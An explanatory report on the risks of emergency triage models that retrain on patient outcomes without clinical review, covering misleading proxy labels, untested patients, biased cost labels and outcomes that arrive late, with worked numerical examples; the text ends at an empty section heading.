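# Emergency triage models that keep learning from patient outcomes without clinical review: risks and safeguards

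## How triage models work and how they could learn from each case

Emergency triage is the sorting of patients by urgency as they arrive at a hospital's emergency department. A triage model is software that uses what staff know about a patient in the first few minutes to estimate the risk of a serious outcome and suggest a priority. Developers build such models from the records of past patients. A hospital can run a *locked model*, which gives the same output for the same input until someone releases a new version, or a *continuously learning model*, whose behaviour changes in use as new cases come in. Continuous learning is attractive because almost every patient leaves a record of how things turned out, and the software could train on it. But the record may be misleading, and the software may rank the next patient before any clinician has checked what it learned.

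### Sorting patients on arrival

A patient who arrives on foot or by ambulance usually sees a triage nurse before any doctor. The nurse asks what is wrong, measures pulse, breathing, temperature, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and assigns the patient an urgency level on a fixed scale. This takes minutes, and the nurse has few or no test results and often no diagnosis.

More than 94% of hospitals in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5, according to *Understanding ENA's Emergency Severity Index Handbook, 5th Edition* (2023), a summary by the training company HealthStream. Under the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook 5th Edition*, the nurse first judges whether the patient is physiologically stable and how likely they are to deteriorate. If the patient seems stable, the nurse then predicts how many resources,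 such as blood tests or scans, the department will need before it can send them home or to a ward. The less urgent ESI levels therefore partly reflect expected workload.

The Australasian Triage Scale also has five categories, but ties each one to a maximum wait. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Policy on the Australasian Triage Scale* (2023) calls for immediate treatment in category 1, and for assessment and treatment to begin within 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes in categories 2 to 5. The college expects departments to meet these limits for 100% of patients in category 1, 80% in category 2, 75% in category 3 and 70% in categories 4 and 5. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Australasian Triage Scale* (2024) includes vomiting without dehydration and a sprained ankle with normal vital signs among its examples of category 4.

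Nurses can make two kinds of triage error. Under-triage gives a patient a lower priority than their condition needs, so someone with a failing heart or a spreading infection sits in the waiting room while treatment would still help. Over-triage gives a patient a higher priority than they need, which takes a bed and staff from someone else and adds to crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes. A department could eliminate under-triage by calling every patient urgent, but it would then have no way to decide whom to treat first. Wong's *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, a 2026 study from a Hong Kong hospital, cites cohorts in which mis-triage affected up to a third of patients. Older people and children may have a higher risk of under-triage, according to the Emergency Nurses Association.

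### A tool in daily use

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built a triage model that is now used in hospitals and sold as TriageGO. Hinson (2023), one of its developers, says the Johns Hopkins emergency department replaced the ESI with it in 2017. According to the manufacturer's news release, Radiometer's *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025), the tool passed through a start-up to the Danaher group and is sold only in the United States.

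The fullest test of TriageGO took place at three emergency departments of the Yale New Haven health system, which adopted it one after another between May 2021 and April 2023. Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before adoption with the 180 days after at each site, and published the results in the journal *NEJM AI* in February 2025. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a 2026 economic study of the same three departments, describe how the tool works. It draws on the patient's age and sex, how they arrived, five vital signs, the main complaint and any active medical problems. From these it estimates three probabilities:

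- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care
- emergency surgery within 12 hours of the emergency department's decision on where the patient goes next
- admission to hospital

Fixed cut-offs turn the probabilities into a recommended level. A high enough risk of critical care or emergency surgery leads to level 1 or 2, and the probability of admission separates levels 3, 4 and 5. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short plain-language explanation of the features that led to it. The nurse records whether they agree and assigns a level, which may differ from the recommended one.

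Use of the levels changed considerably. The table gives before-and-after figures from Levin and colleagues, based on 174,648 visits. The row for levels 1 and 2 was calculated by subtraction from their counts.

| | 180 days before | 180 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% of visits | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

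After adjusting for other influences, Taylor and colleagues attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. Moving patients to less urgent triage levels would not be worthwhile if it hid the sick ones, but the results on this point are encouraging. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report that quotes the paper at length, nurses using the tool identified more of the patients who later needed critical care, and such patients reached it more than two hours sooner.

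The study had no comparison departments working without the tool over the same months, so seasonal swings and other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the difference. It also does not show whether patients ended up healthier. Nurses who mostly agreed with the recommendations generally did better than the software alone, while those who mostly disagreed did worse. Taylor and colleagues concede that the nurses who agreed may have been better clinicians to begin with. Levin and Hinson also have a commercial interest in the technology, since they work for a Danaher subsidiary and are entitled to royalties, and Taylor reports research funding from another Danaher subsidiary.

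### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a model scores ten patients, two of whom later need intensive care. It gives those two patients risks of 0.60 and 0.20. Of the other eight, one gets 0.40, one gets 0.30, four get 0.10 and two get 0.05.

*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. Two patients with the outcome and eight without make 16 pairs. The patient with the outcome who scored 0.60 ranks above all eight, and the one who scored 0.20 ranks above six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Random ranking would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

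*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. The ten risks add up to 2.0, and two patients had the outcome, so the predictions are right on average. With real data, analysts make the same comparison within groups of patients with similar predicted risks.

The *false positive rate* is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags as having it. It depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.35, the model flags one of the eight patients without the outcome (12.5%) and misses the sick patient who scored 0.20. Lowering the cut-off to 0.15 catches both sick patients but doubles the false positive rate to 25%.

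Halving every risk leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.875. But the model now predicts one case where there are two, and with the cut-off at 0.35 it flags nobody. A tool like TriageGO, which uses cut-offs to convert probabilities to triage levels, could fail in this way and still have an excellent AUROC.

This matters because most of the published evidence concerns AUROC. A meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (Ashour, 2026) pooled four studies of models that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adult emergency patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). Results varied among the studies far more than chance would explain, so the range in which a new study's result should fall is wider, from 0.803 to 0.922. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the model's AUROC was 0.065 to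 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage.

Ashour notes that many of the studies reported calibration poorly or not at all, that few tested the model at a hospital other than the one that supplied the data, and that a good AUROC does not establish better decisions at the cut-offs a hospital would use. Ashour projects that models could avoid 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but would add 45 to 120 false alarms, a projection based on assumed rates and cut-offs. There is even less evidence from actual use. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review with a search covering 2020 to 2025, includes only six studies.

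### The learning cycle

For a model to learn from its own patients, six things have to happen in order. An invented patient makes them easier to follow.

1. Score. A woman of 74 arrives short of breath. The model puts her risk of needing critical care at 0.20, and the software recommends level 3.
2. Action. The nurse accepts level 3, and the woman waits in the ordinary queue.
3. Outcome. She gets worse that evening, and doctors move her to intensive care.
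4. Label. The hospital's database enters a 1 against her visit under "critical care". This entry is the *outcome label*, the recorded event that the model is trained to predict. It is also a *proxy label*, because it stands in for her urgency at the door, which nobody recorded.
5. Update. The software adjusts itself so that similar patients will score higher.
6. Release. The adjusted version starts to score new arrivals.

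The cycle then repeats with a slightly different model. Developers of a locked model follow the same steps, but they stop collecting labels and training at some point, and someone decides when the model is fit to use. A continuously learning model can be updated from new labels and released without anyone making that decision, whether once a year, every night or after each patient.

### Four ways for a system to change

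The update can take quite different technical forms, and they differ in how much they alter and how visible the alteration is.

The most literal form of learning from each case is to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set how much each feature counts, after every batch of new patients. The standard rule is gradient descent:

θ_new = θ_old − η × (1/n) × Σ ∇L(yᵢ, pᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights, n for the number of patients in the batch, pᵢ for the predicted risk of patient i and yᵢ for the label (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not). L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was. Its gradient, ∇L, points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the update moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In logistic regression, a common and simple risk model, the gradient for one patient is (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, where xᵢ is the patient's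 list of features.

For the 74-year-old woman, p − y is 0.20 − 1, or −0.80. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch of one, the weight on "short of breath" rises by 0.008. That change alone raises the predicted odds for the next breathless patient by less than 1%. If she had gone home well, the weight would have fallen by 0.002. A single case has little effect, but a thousand cases with labels biased in the same direction have a large one. The formula has no term for whether a label is correct.

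Full retraining replaces the old model with a new one fitted from scratch to a fresh set of records, perhaps from the last two years. It suits models that cannot be updated in small steps. *What if AI ran ER triage?* reports that TriageGO uses random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. A random forest has no weights that gradient updates could adjust, so it is usually rebuilt. Retraining can shift the scores of many kinds of patient at once, but it produces a distinct new version that someone could test.

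Recalibration corrects a model's output without changing the model itself. A common method converts each predicted risk p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then multiplies by one number and adds another, with both numbers chosen so that predictions match recent outcome rates. As long as the multiplier is positive, the order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC. The cut-offs can also be changed. In a system that assigns triage levels by cut-off, a small shift in the predicted risks or the cut-offs can move a large group of patients from one queue to another at once.

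A newer way for triage systems to learn is by adding cases to a searchable collection. Some systems search such a collection for similar past patients and give those cases to a large language model along with the new patient's triage notes. If the hospital added each new visit and its outcome to the collection, the system would count as continuously learning, because the same patient could get a different triage level a month later even though the language model itself had not changed.

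Wong describes a collection of this kind, containing 3,000 visits from 2024, at Princess Margaret Hospital in Hong Kong. For each new patient, the system retrieves relevant sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar past cases, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 uses both to choose a category. On 236 visits from 2023, the system matched the consensus of senior nurses 80% of the time, against 54% for the same language model without guidelines or cases. Over-triage fell from 28.8% to 12.7%. Under-triage was low in both, at three patients against four, too few to show a difference.

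Wong assembled this store once for a retrospective study, and the published method has no step that adds later visits. The store contains what nurses wrote at triage and the category they chose, with all later events removed. Even if it grew every day, the system would learn to imitate nurses and would learn nothing from how their patients fared. To learn from outcomes, it would also need the label step. Another country could not use the collection unchanged, because a category 4 patient may wait 120 minutes in Hong Kong and 60 in Australia.

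### Where a clinician could look

A clinician can check one patient's score (*case review*), the outcome used for training (*label review*), or a new version of the model before it goes live (*release review*). The nurse at Yale who reads a recommendation and overrides it is doing case review. In label review, a doctor reads the 74-year-old woman's notes and asks whether she was already critically ill on arrival or became so while she waited. In release review, a group of emergency physicians might compare the old and new versions on the same few hundred patients.

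When a model learns "without clinical review", label review and release review are missing. Case review may well remain, but it cannot catch misleading labels because the nurse sees the score before the outcome occurs. If the nurse overrides the score, that corrects one patient's priority but does not change the model. If the software assigned the level by itself, case review would be missing too. Engineers may still run automatic tests before each release, and regulators have their own conditions for changing a medical device, but neither safeguard involves a clinician checking the labels.

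No published account of TriageGO cited here describes it learning in this way. Levin and colleagues call its algorithms site-specific, as does Radiometer's *Clinical intelligence to support Acute and Critical Care Clinicians*, but neither describes how or when anyone updates them. Hinson mentions a stream of outcome data at Johns Hopkins that goes to nursing leaders and quality staff so that people can learn from it. In Singapore, researchers behind the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction, a machine-learning tool that estimates the risk of death, concluded that a randomised trial before introduction was not feasible. Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues, in *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, defend continued evaluation in use instead, which also means people studying the tool rather than the tool retraining itself.

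These systems are only part of the market, so a self-updating triage product may exist elsewhere. None of them provides a record of what happens when triage software retrains on its own patients for months with no clinician checking the labels or the releases. Much of the evidence on that question comes from simulations and from clinical models that predict related outcomes, such as sepsis or death in hospital. How well this evidence applies to triage depends on how closely those settings share the features of the cycle described above, starting with the label.

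## What recorded outcomes say about urgency, and what they miss

Hospital databases don't record how urgent a patient's case was, because urgency depends on the harm that waiting would have caused, and the databases hold only what happened under the care the patient actually got. Developers therefore train models on events that tend to follow serious illness. TriageGO predicts critical care, emergency surgery and admission. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 emergency departments, is building a triage tool from more than six million visits. *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, a profile from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists the tool's targets as critical illness, admission and eligibility for "fast track", a separate stream for patients who need little treatment. All of these proxy labels depend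 partly on how ill the patient was and partly on available beds, rules, money and other people's decisions, so a model trained on them learns the effects of all these factors together.

### Five common labels

Admission is the most convenient label, because it is common and the hospital records it within hours, but it depends heavily on circumstances. When the wards are full, a doctor may send home a patient they would have kept on a quieter day. A woman of 85 with a broken wrist may need a bed because nobody at home can help her dress. An insurer's rules may decide a borderline case, and a patient who refuses to stay counts as a discharge. Doctors also differ from one another. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which emergency physicians' admission decisions varied twofold.

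Distance from the hospital also affects admission. At Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia, 47.6% of visits by regional and remote patients ended in admission, against 18.8% for patients from the city, according to Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*. The gap probably reflects both more serious illness, since few families travel for hours with a minor complaint, and reluctance to send a child home to a town far from help. The label is 1 whether a child was admitted because of illness or because home was too far away.

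Intensive care admission is a stricter label, but hospitals differ in how many intensive care beds they have and in what their ordinary wards can manage. The label also misses many people who needed quick attention. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* followed 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness. Half had acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart, but only 30.4% of the 145 went to a critical care unit. So at least 19% of the patients had a dangerous heart condition but would get a 0 under this label. Measured against this label, the ESI over-triaged 65.5% of patients.

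Death is hard to miscode, but it is rare and depends on age, existing disease and whether the patient had chosen to limit treatment. A death at home after discharge appears in the hospital's data only if the hospital links its records to a death register, and even then often after a delay.

An emergency intervention, such as a breathing tube or a drug to raise blood pressure, is a closer measure of urgency because staff had to act fast. But staff intervene only if they recognise the problem, so a patient whose heart attack nobody noticed is labelled 0, the same as a patient who needed no intervention. Treatment that paramedics gave in the ambulance may also be missing from the department's records.

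A return visit within 72 hours can mean that a patient went home too early, but it can also be a planned wound check or a visit by someone without a family doctor. Patients who go to a different hospital, stay away because of the bill or die at home have no recorded return visit, so they look like successes.

### A good outcome after fast care

A man arrives with his throat swelling from an allergic reaction. The nurse sends him straight in, a doctor gives him adrenaline within minutes, and he goes home that evening. His record contains no admission, intensive care, death or return visit, so unless the developers count adrenaline as an emergency intervention, it looks like the record of a patient who could have waited.

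Suppose the man's risk of serious harm is 30% if he waits an hour and 2% if staff treat him at once. A second patient, with advanced cancer and pneumonia, has a risk of 60% if she waits and 58% if she does not. Waiting adds 28 percentage points to his risk and 2 to hers, so he is the more urgent patient. But if the hospital treats both kinds of patient promptly, its records will show harm in 2% of cases like his and 58% of cases like hers. A model that accurately predicts these outcomes will rank her far ahead of him.

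Urgency is the difference between a patient's outcome with waiting and the outcome without it, but a hospital can record only one of the two for each patient. Adding more patients does not solve this if staff always treat a certain kind of patient quickly. A patient may also need prompt care for other reasons, such as pain.

Many patients in real admission data might resemble the man. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, studied 589,310 visits to a general hospital in Perth that treats adults and children. Of the patients whom nurses put in category 1, for immediate treatment, 80.1% were admitted. The nurses may have been too cautious with some of the rest, while others may have been in real danger until someone treated them.

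### Patients who leave, die or move

Before training, someone has to decide how to code visits that end in neither an ordinary admission nor an ordinary discharge. The two Perth studies tested models that forecast how many beds a hospital will need, and their coding mostly suits that purpose, since a patient who walks out does not need a bed. If a hospital reused the same labels for triage, the model would learn something different from them. The table shows the general hospital's coding.

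| What happened | Label | What a triage model would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Patient left before a clinician saw them | Discharge | Similar patients are low-risk |
| Patient left against medical advice | Discharge | Refusing care is the same as not needing it |
| Patient died in the department | None (visit removed) | Nothing |
| Patient went to another hospital | Admission | Similar patients are high-risk, whatever the reason for the transfer |
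| Patient went to the short-stay ward | Admission | A short observation stay is equal to a long ward stay |

The children's study also counted patients who left against medical advice as discharges and short stays as admissions. It excluded 477 visits in which the patient either died in the department (fewer than 50 visits) or was too old for a children's hospital.

Patients who leave without being seen are a particular problem for triage, because they have usually waited. Suppose a man with chest pain gets a low priority, gives up after four hours and has a heart attack at home. His recorded outcome is "discharge", which makes the low priority look correct. If enough patients like him leave, the model will learn to rate his kind of chest pain as low risk.

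Leaving out deaths has a smaller effect on the totals, but it affects the patients triage is meant to find. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients who arrive with the same signs, 10 die in the department, 30 are admitted to a ward and 60 go home. The risk of a serious outcome is 40% if developers count both deaths and admissions, 33% (30 of 90) if they remove the patients who died, and 30% if they keep those patients but code them as "not admitted". The label understates risk more for conditions that kill faster, because more patients die before they can be admitted.

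Williams and colleagues also tried counting transfers as discharges and leaving them out, and the general hospital's model scored better both ways. They still counted transfers as admissions, a judgement about what the label was for, because those patients often occupy a bed for hours or days before they move. An automatic process set to use the best-scoring coding would have replaced theirs.

### Disease that nobody tested for

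Labels based on a diagnosis also miss disease in patients whom nobody tested, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. Developers usually record untested patients as negative, because a model trained only on tested patients might not apply to everyone else. Many sepsis models are trained this way, since their definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, relies on laboratory results.

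In a simplified example, two groups of 1,000 patients both have a true disease rate of 10%. Clinicians test 80% of group A and 50% of group B. The test is always right, and whether a patient is tested is unrelated to whether they are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Share tested | 80% | 50% |
| Cases found | 80 | 50 |
| Cases recorded as negative | 20 | 50 |
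| Apparent disease rate | 8% | 5% |

A model that can tell the groups apart will wrongly predict three-eighths less disease in group B. The usual checks on records set aside from the same data will not reveal the mistake, because the model predicts 5% for group B and the records also show 5%, so calibration looks perfect. In practice, clinicians tend to test people who look ill, so they find a larger share of cases than this example suggests, but they still miss some, and possibly more in one group than another.

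Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) found in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that unequal testing does not always make a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. If both groups have the same mix of features, and the same features carry the same risk in each, the model cannot distinguish the groups, so it scores them alike. In the example above, it would give everyone a risk of 6.5%, which is too low for both groups equally.

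When patient groups differ, unrecorded cases can make a model perform better for one group than another. In simulations with ten patient features, Chang and colleagues raised the risk threshold at which clinicians would test one group. When that group had more disease, the gap in AUROC between the groups grew as more cases went unrecorded. When it had less disease, the gap stayed at or below 0.01 because there were fewer cases to miss. Gaps also opened when the same features meant different things in the two groups, as can happen with heart attacks, whose symptoms can differ between women and men.

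Chang and colleagues looked at 417,923 admissions at a Boston hospital and found that Black patients were less likely than White patients to have several common tests. These raw rates don't show that anyone was under-tested, because the two groups may have arrived with different illnesses. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, partly addressed this problem. It used emergency visits at the Boston hospital and one in Michigan, and paired Black and White patients of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and triage score.

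In Boston, matching shrank the gap in complete blood counts from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients were still more likely to have a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood (10.3% against 9.5%), while Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test for heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%). The Michigan results were similar. These gaps are far smaller than the one in the worked example, and neither group had more of every test. The study cannot show whether one group had too few tests or the other too many.

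Its figures on admission matter more for triage, because admission is a common training label. Among the matched Boston visits, 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients were admitted. A model trained on admission could learn that difference as a difference in urgency.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes a partial correction. Its method trains a model on tested patients, then uses it to estimate the probability that each untested patient had the disease. It refits the model to those estimates together with the real results, and repeats the estimation and refitting until the estimates stop changing. In the worked example, a successful run would bring the estimates for both groups back towards 10%. The method is least reliable when clinicians choose whom to test based on something nobody records, such as a patient looking grey.

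### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known case of a misleading label in health care comes from outside the emergency department. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that picks patients for extra help with complex illness. The study used the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, along with their later costs and medical records. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year and did not use race as an input.

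The algorithm predicted cost almost equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions because they received less care, so an accurate prediction of cost understated their needs. In a simulation that removed the gap in health at equal scores, the Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

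Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Doctors helped decide who joined the real programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores, and the difference could have been due to chance.

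Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the result. A new label that combined cost with health reduced one measure of the bias by 86%. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports a reduction of 84%.

Developers have since created checks based on this finding. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether the predicted event is a suitable proxy for need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that could identify the least biased available label using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. The method can only compare labels already collected.

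Giving a model more data about each patient can make its predictions of urgency worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that when the label is a proxy, an extra input can improve predictions of the proxy and worsen predictions of what it stands for. This happens when, among otherwise similar patients, the input rises with the proxy but falls with what the proxy stands for. The paper's main example is policing, but postcode and previous admissions, both used in the Perth children's model, could behave in the same way. Suppose two children have each been in hospital three times, and one lives five hours away. If doctors admit distant children more readily, three admissions suggest less illness in the distant child than in the other. A model trained on admission would still raise the distant child's score, which would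 be right for planning beds but wrong for deciding who sees a doctor first.

Nobody uses cost to set emergency priorities, but the lower ESI levels partly reflect expected workload. The number of tests and treatments a patient actually receives has the same weakness as cost.

### Outcomes as a check on clinicians

The largest study of triage errors is a good argument against training models on the levels nurses assign instead of on outcomes. Sax and colleagues examined 5,315,176 adult visits to Kaiser's 21 emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote rules for judging each triage level by what happened afterwards. A patient at level 3 counted as under-triaged if they later had a critical intervention, such as help with breathing. A patient at level 2 or 3 counted as over-triaged if they used fewer than two kinds of resource, such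 as laboratory tests or scans. The rules put patients who died in the department in the most critical group, whereas the Perth studies had excluded them.

By these rules, nurses over-triaged 28.9% of patients and under-triaged 3.3%. They had given level 1 or 2 to 65.9% of the patients who had a critical intervention. The rest included stroke patients at level 4 and patients in septic shock at level 3. A model trained to copy nurses' decisions would learn to assign those same levels, and so would a system like Wong's. Such a model would also copy any unfairness in those decisions. After adjustment for other differences, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be under-triaged. Outcome labels have faults, but they can expose errors of this kind.

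Rules based on recorded outcomes can also count a nurse's triage decision as wrong because of something that happened later. Among level 3 patients who counted as under-triaged because of a drug they received, about half had been given concentrated glucose for low blood sugar. Some may have arrived with normal blood sugar that fell while they waited. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot fully account for patients who get worse after triage. The finding may still be useful, because patients on insulin or similar drugs had a 30% higher risk of under-triage, and a nurse could act on that at triage.

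Black patients were also 4.6% more likely to count as over-triaged, but this result needs more caution because a blood test is one of the resources in the rule. If Black patients get slightly fewer blood tests for the same complaint, as the matched study found, some would look over-triaged because they received less care.

An alternative is to have experts read the records, as more than three-quarters of earlier triage studies did, according to a review that Sax and colleagues cite. Experts can take account of pain, distress and confusion, which databases record poorly. But they are slow, and they usually know how the case ended, which makes it hard for them to judge what a nurse should have noticed at triage. Earlier estimates of ESI error ranged from 12% to 45% of visits, partly because researchers defined error differently.

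To test the Kaiser rules, pairs of clinicians reviewed 200 records without seeing the computer's result. They agreed with it 96% of the time, and most disagreements involved pain, long consultations or social problems. This is reassuring, but the reviewers were the same eight people who had written the rules. The figure also does not show how often two clinicians would disagree with each other.

A later study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), applied the rules to 5,929 patients with a major heart attack, a tear in the aorta or bleeding around the brain. Two physicians who checked 50 of the records agreed with more than 95% of the "correct" and "under-triaged" labels but with fewer than half of the "over-triaged" ones. Many of the patients labelled over-triaged had been rightly placed at level 1 but had left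 the department before receiving any critical treatment there. Some were heart attack patients whom paramedics had diagnosed on the way and who went straight through to the team that would reopen the artery. Because these patients received little treatment in the department, the rules wrongly classed them as over-triaged.

The same rules could err in the other direction. A heart attack patient at level 2 who reached that team within an hour counted as under-triaged, even if the department had done well. But the under-triage labels also reflected real delays. Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta waited about 18 minutes longer for an order for drugs to slow the heart, and those with bleeding around the brain waited about 33 minutes longer for an order for drugs to lower their blood pressure.

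Of the 5,929 patients, 118 (2%) had the unreliable "over-triaged" label. A clinician who reviewed 50 records at random would expect to see one of them, and could approve the whole set after agreeing with 98% of the labels. To find a fault like this, reviewers have to sample each kind of label separately within each serious condition.

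## Outcomes that arrive after the model has already updated

The learning cycle works only if the outcome label is ready when the software updates, and often it is not. A hospital knows within hours whether it admitted a patient, but it may take more than a month to learn that a patient it sent home has died, and it never learns some outcomes. Software that updates every night must still handle patients whose outcomes are missing. The simplest option is to label them 0, as if nothing had gone wrong, but a model trained that way will underestimate risk.

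### When each outcome becomes known

*Registry-Based Surveillance of Severe Acute Respiratory Infections in Norway During 2021–2024* (Seppälä, Bøås and colleagues, 2025) measured how long records of 17,879 admissions from the winter of 2023–24 took to reach a national database. Return visits can take longer to appear. *Emergency Department Patients Who Leave Before Treatment Is Complete* followed 20,158 patients who left a hospital system's emergency departments early, a third of whom came back within 30 days. Deaths outside hospital must first be entered in a civil register. In England and Wales, the median delay from death to registration was seven days in 2022, according to the Office for National Statistics. PoliticsHome reports that a minister has since put it at eight.

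| Outcome | When the record is available |
|---|---|
| Admission | Within hours in the hospital's own system; a median of 1 day in the Norwegian database |
| Death in hospital or within 14 days of discharge | A median of 3 days after the death (Norway) |
| Diagnosis code | A median of 5 days after admission, and 10 or more for a quarter of patients (Norway) |
| Intensive care code | A median of 6 days after intensive care began, and 12 or more for a quarter (Norway) |
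| Return visit | 52% of 30-day returns within 2 days, 76% within 10 |
| Death within 30 days, anywhere | 30 days, plus about a week for registration, plus the time to link the records |
| Event at another hospital | Possibly never |

A hospital's own bed system would show a move to intensive care sooner than a national code does. Diagnosis codes are usually unavailable until the patient leaves, and only a quarter of the Norwegian patients had one before their final discharge.

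Some deaths that matter a great deal to triage are among the slowest to be recorded. Coroners investigate sudden and unexplained deaths, which probably include many that happen soon after an emergency department sends someone home. Deaths certified by coroners took a median of 26 days to register in 2022. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS response to DH consultation on reforms to Death Certification June 2016* (2016) cites older figures showing that one in five deaths at ages 5 to 44 went unregistered for at least six months.

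Delaying the model's update does not help when only another hospital recorded the outcome. In the United States, 8.2% of emergency patients return within three days, and 32% of those returns are to a different institution, according to research cited in *Influence of Previous Emergency Department Visit Information on Care of Current Patients*. *High-risk Return Visits to United States Emergency Departments, 2010–2018* gives a similar share. *Patients Who Use Multiple EDs* found that people who use several departments are also more likely to be frequent visitors, so the missing outcomes will not be spread evenly across patients.

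Hospitals also fail to record some deaths. Sanz Vidorreta, Dudley and colleagues (*Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased*, 2024) checked the records of seriously ill primary care patients in California against a state death file. Of 3,596 deaths, 676 (19%) were missing from the field that shows whether a patient is alive. Patients whose deaths were missing were slightly older and lived in more vulnerable areas, so a model trained on that field would underestimate risk most for patients like them. In 23 of 71 records that reviewers read in full, a note or letter showed that the patient had died, so a clinician reviewing the labels could have found those deaths.

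Combining sources captures more deaths, but some of the added records may be wrong. *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compared records from two health systems with a federal death file. Among patients who had used both systems, 19,691 deaths appeared in at least one source, but only 209 appeared in all three. The federal file was the only source for 20% of the deaths. Some of those may be errors, since 8.5% of the patients it listed as dead had a hospital visit more than a year later.

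### How an unfinished case becomes a false negative

Suppose an emergency department sends 1,000 patients home or to the waiting room, and 40 of them later have a serious event. By day three, the hospital knows of 20. Of the other 980 patients, 960 will never have an event, and 20 have one that has not yet happened or reached the database. If the software labels all 980 as 0 (no event), the apparent risk is 2%, when the true risk is 4%.

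The gradient update described earlier will make even a correct model underestimate risk. If the model predicts 4% for everyone, its predictions add up to 40 and the labels add up to 20, so the errors (p − y) sum to 20. With complete labels, they would sum to zero. Each such batch lowers the predicted risk until it settles at 2%.

The model can also rank patients incorrectly. Suppose 500 of the patients have a complaint that turns serious quickly and 500 have one that turns serious slowly, with 20 events in each group. By day three the hospital knows of 16 events in the fast group and 4 in the slow one. The model learns risks of 3.2% and 0.8% and ranks the slow group lower, even though both groups were equally at risk.

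Automatic testing may not catch the errors a model learns from incomplete outcomes. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023), a study of online advertising, compared a model trained on incomplete labels with one trained on complete labels. The model trained on incomplete labels did better on cases with the shortest delays, but fell further behind as delays lengthened. A hospital that tested a new version on last week's patients would have mostly quick outcomes, so it might choose the worse version.

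Some systems correct the label later. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes a method that immediately adds every case to the training data as a negative, then adds a second copy as a positive if the event occurs. With 1,000 cases and 40 events, the data eventually contain 1,040 rows, 40 of them positive, so the apparent risk is 3.8% instead of 4%. That error is small, but a group with a true risk of 50% would appear to have a risk of 33%. Dividing the apparent risk by one minus itself gives the true risk (0.333/0.667 = 0.5), but only after the late events have arrived.

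### A new illness that is spreading

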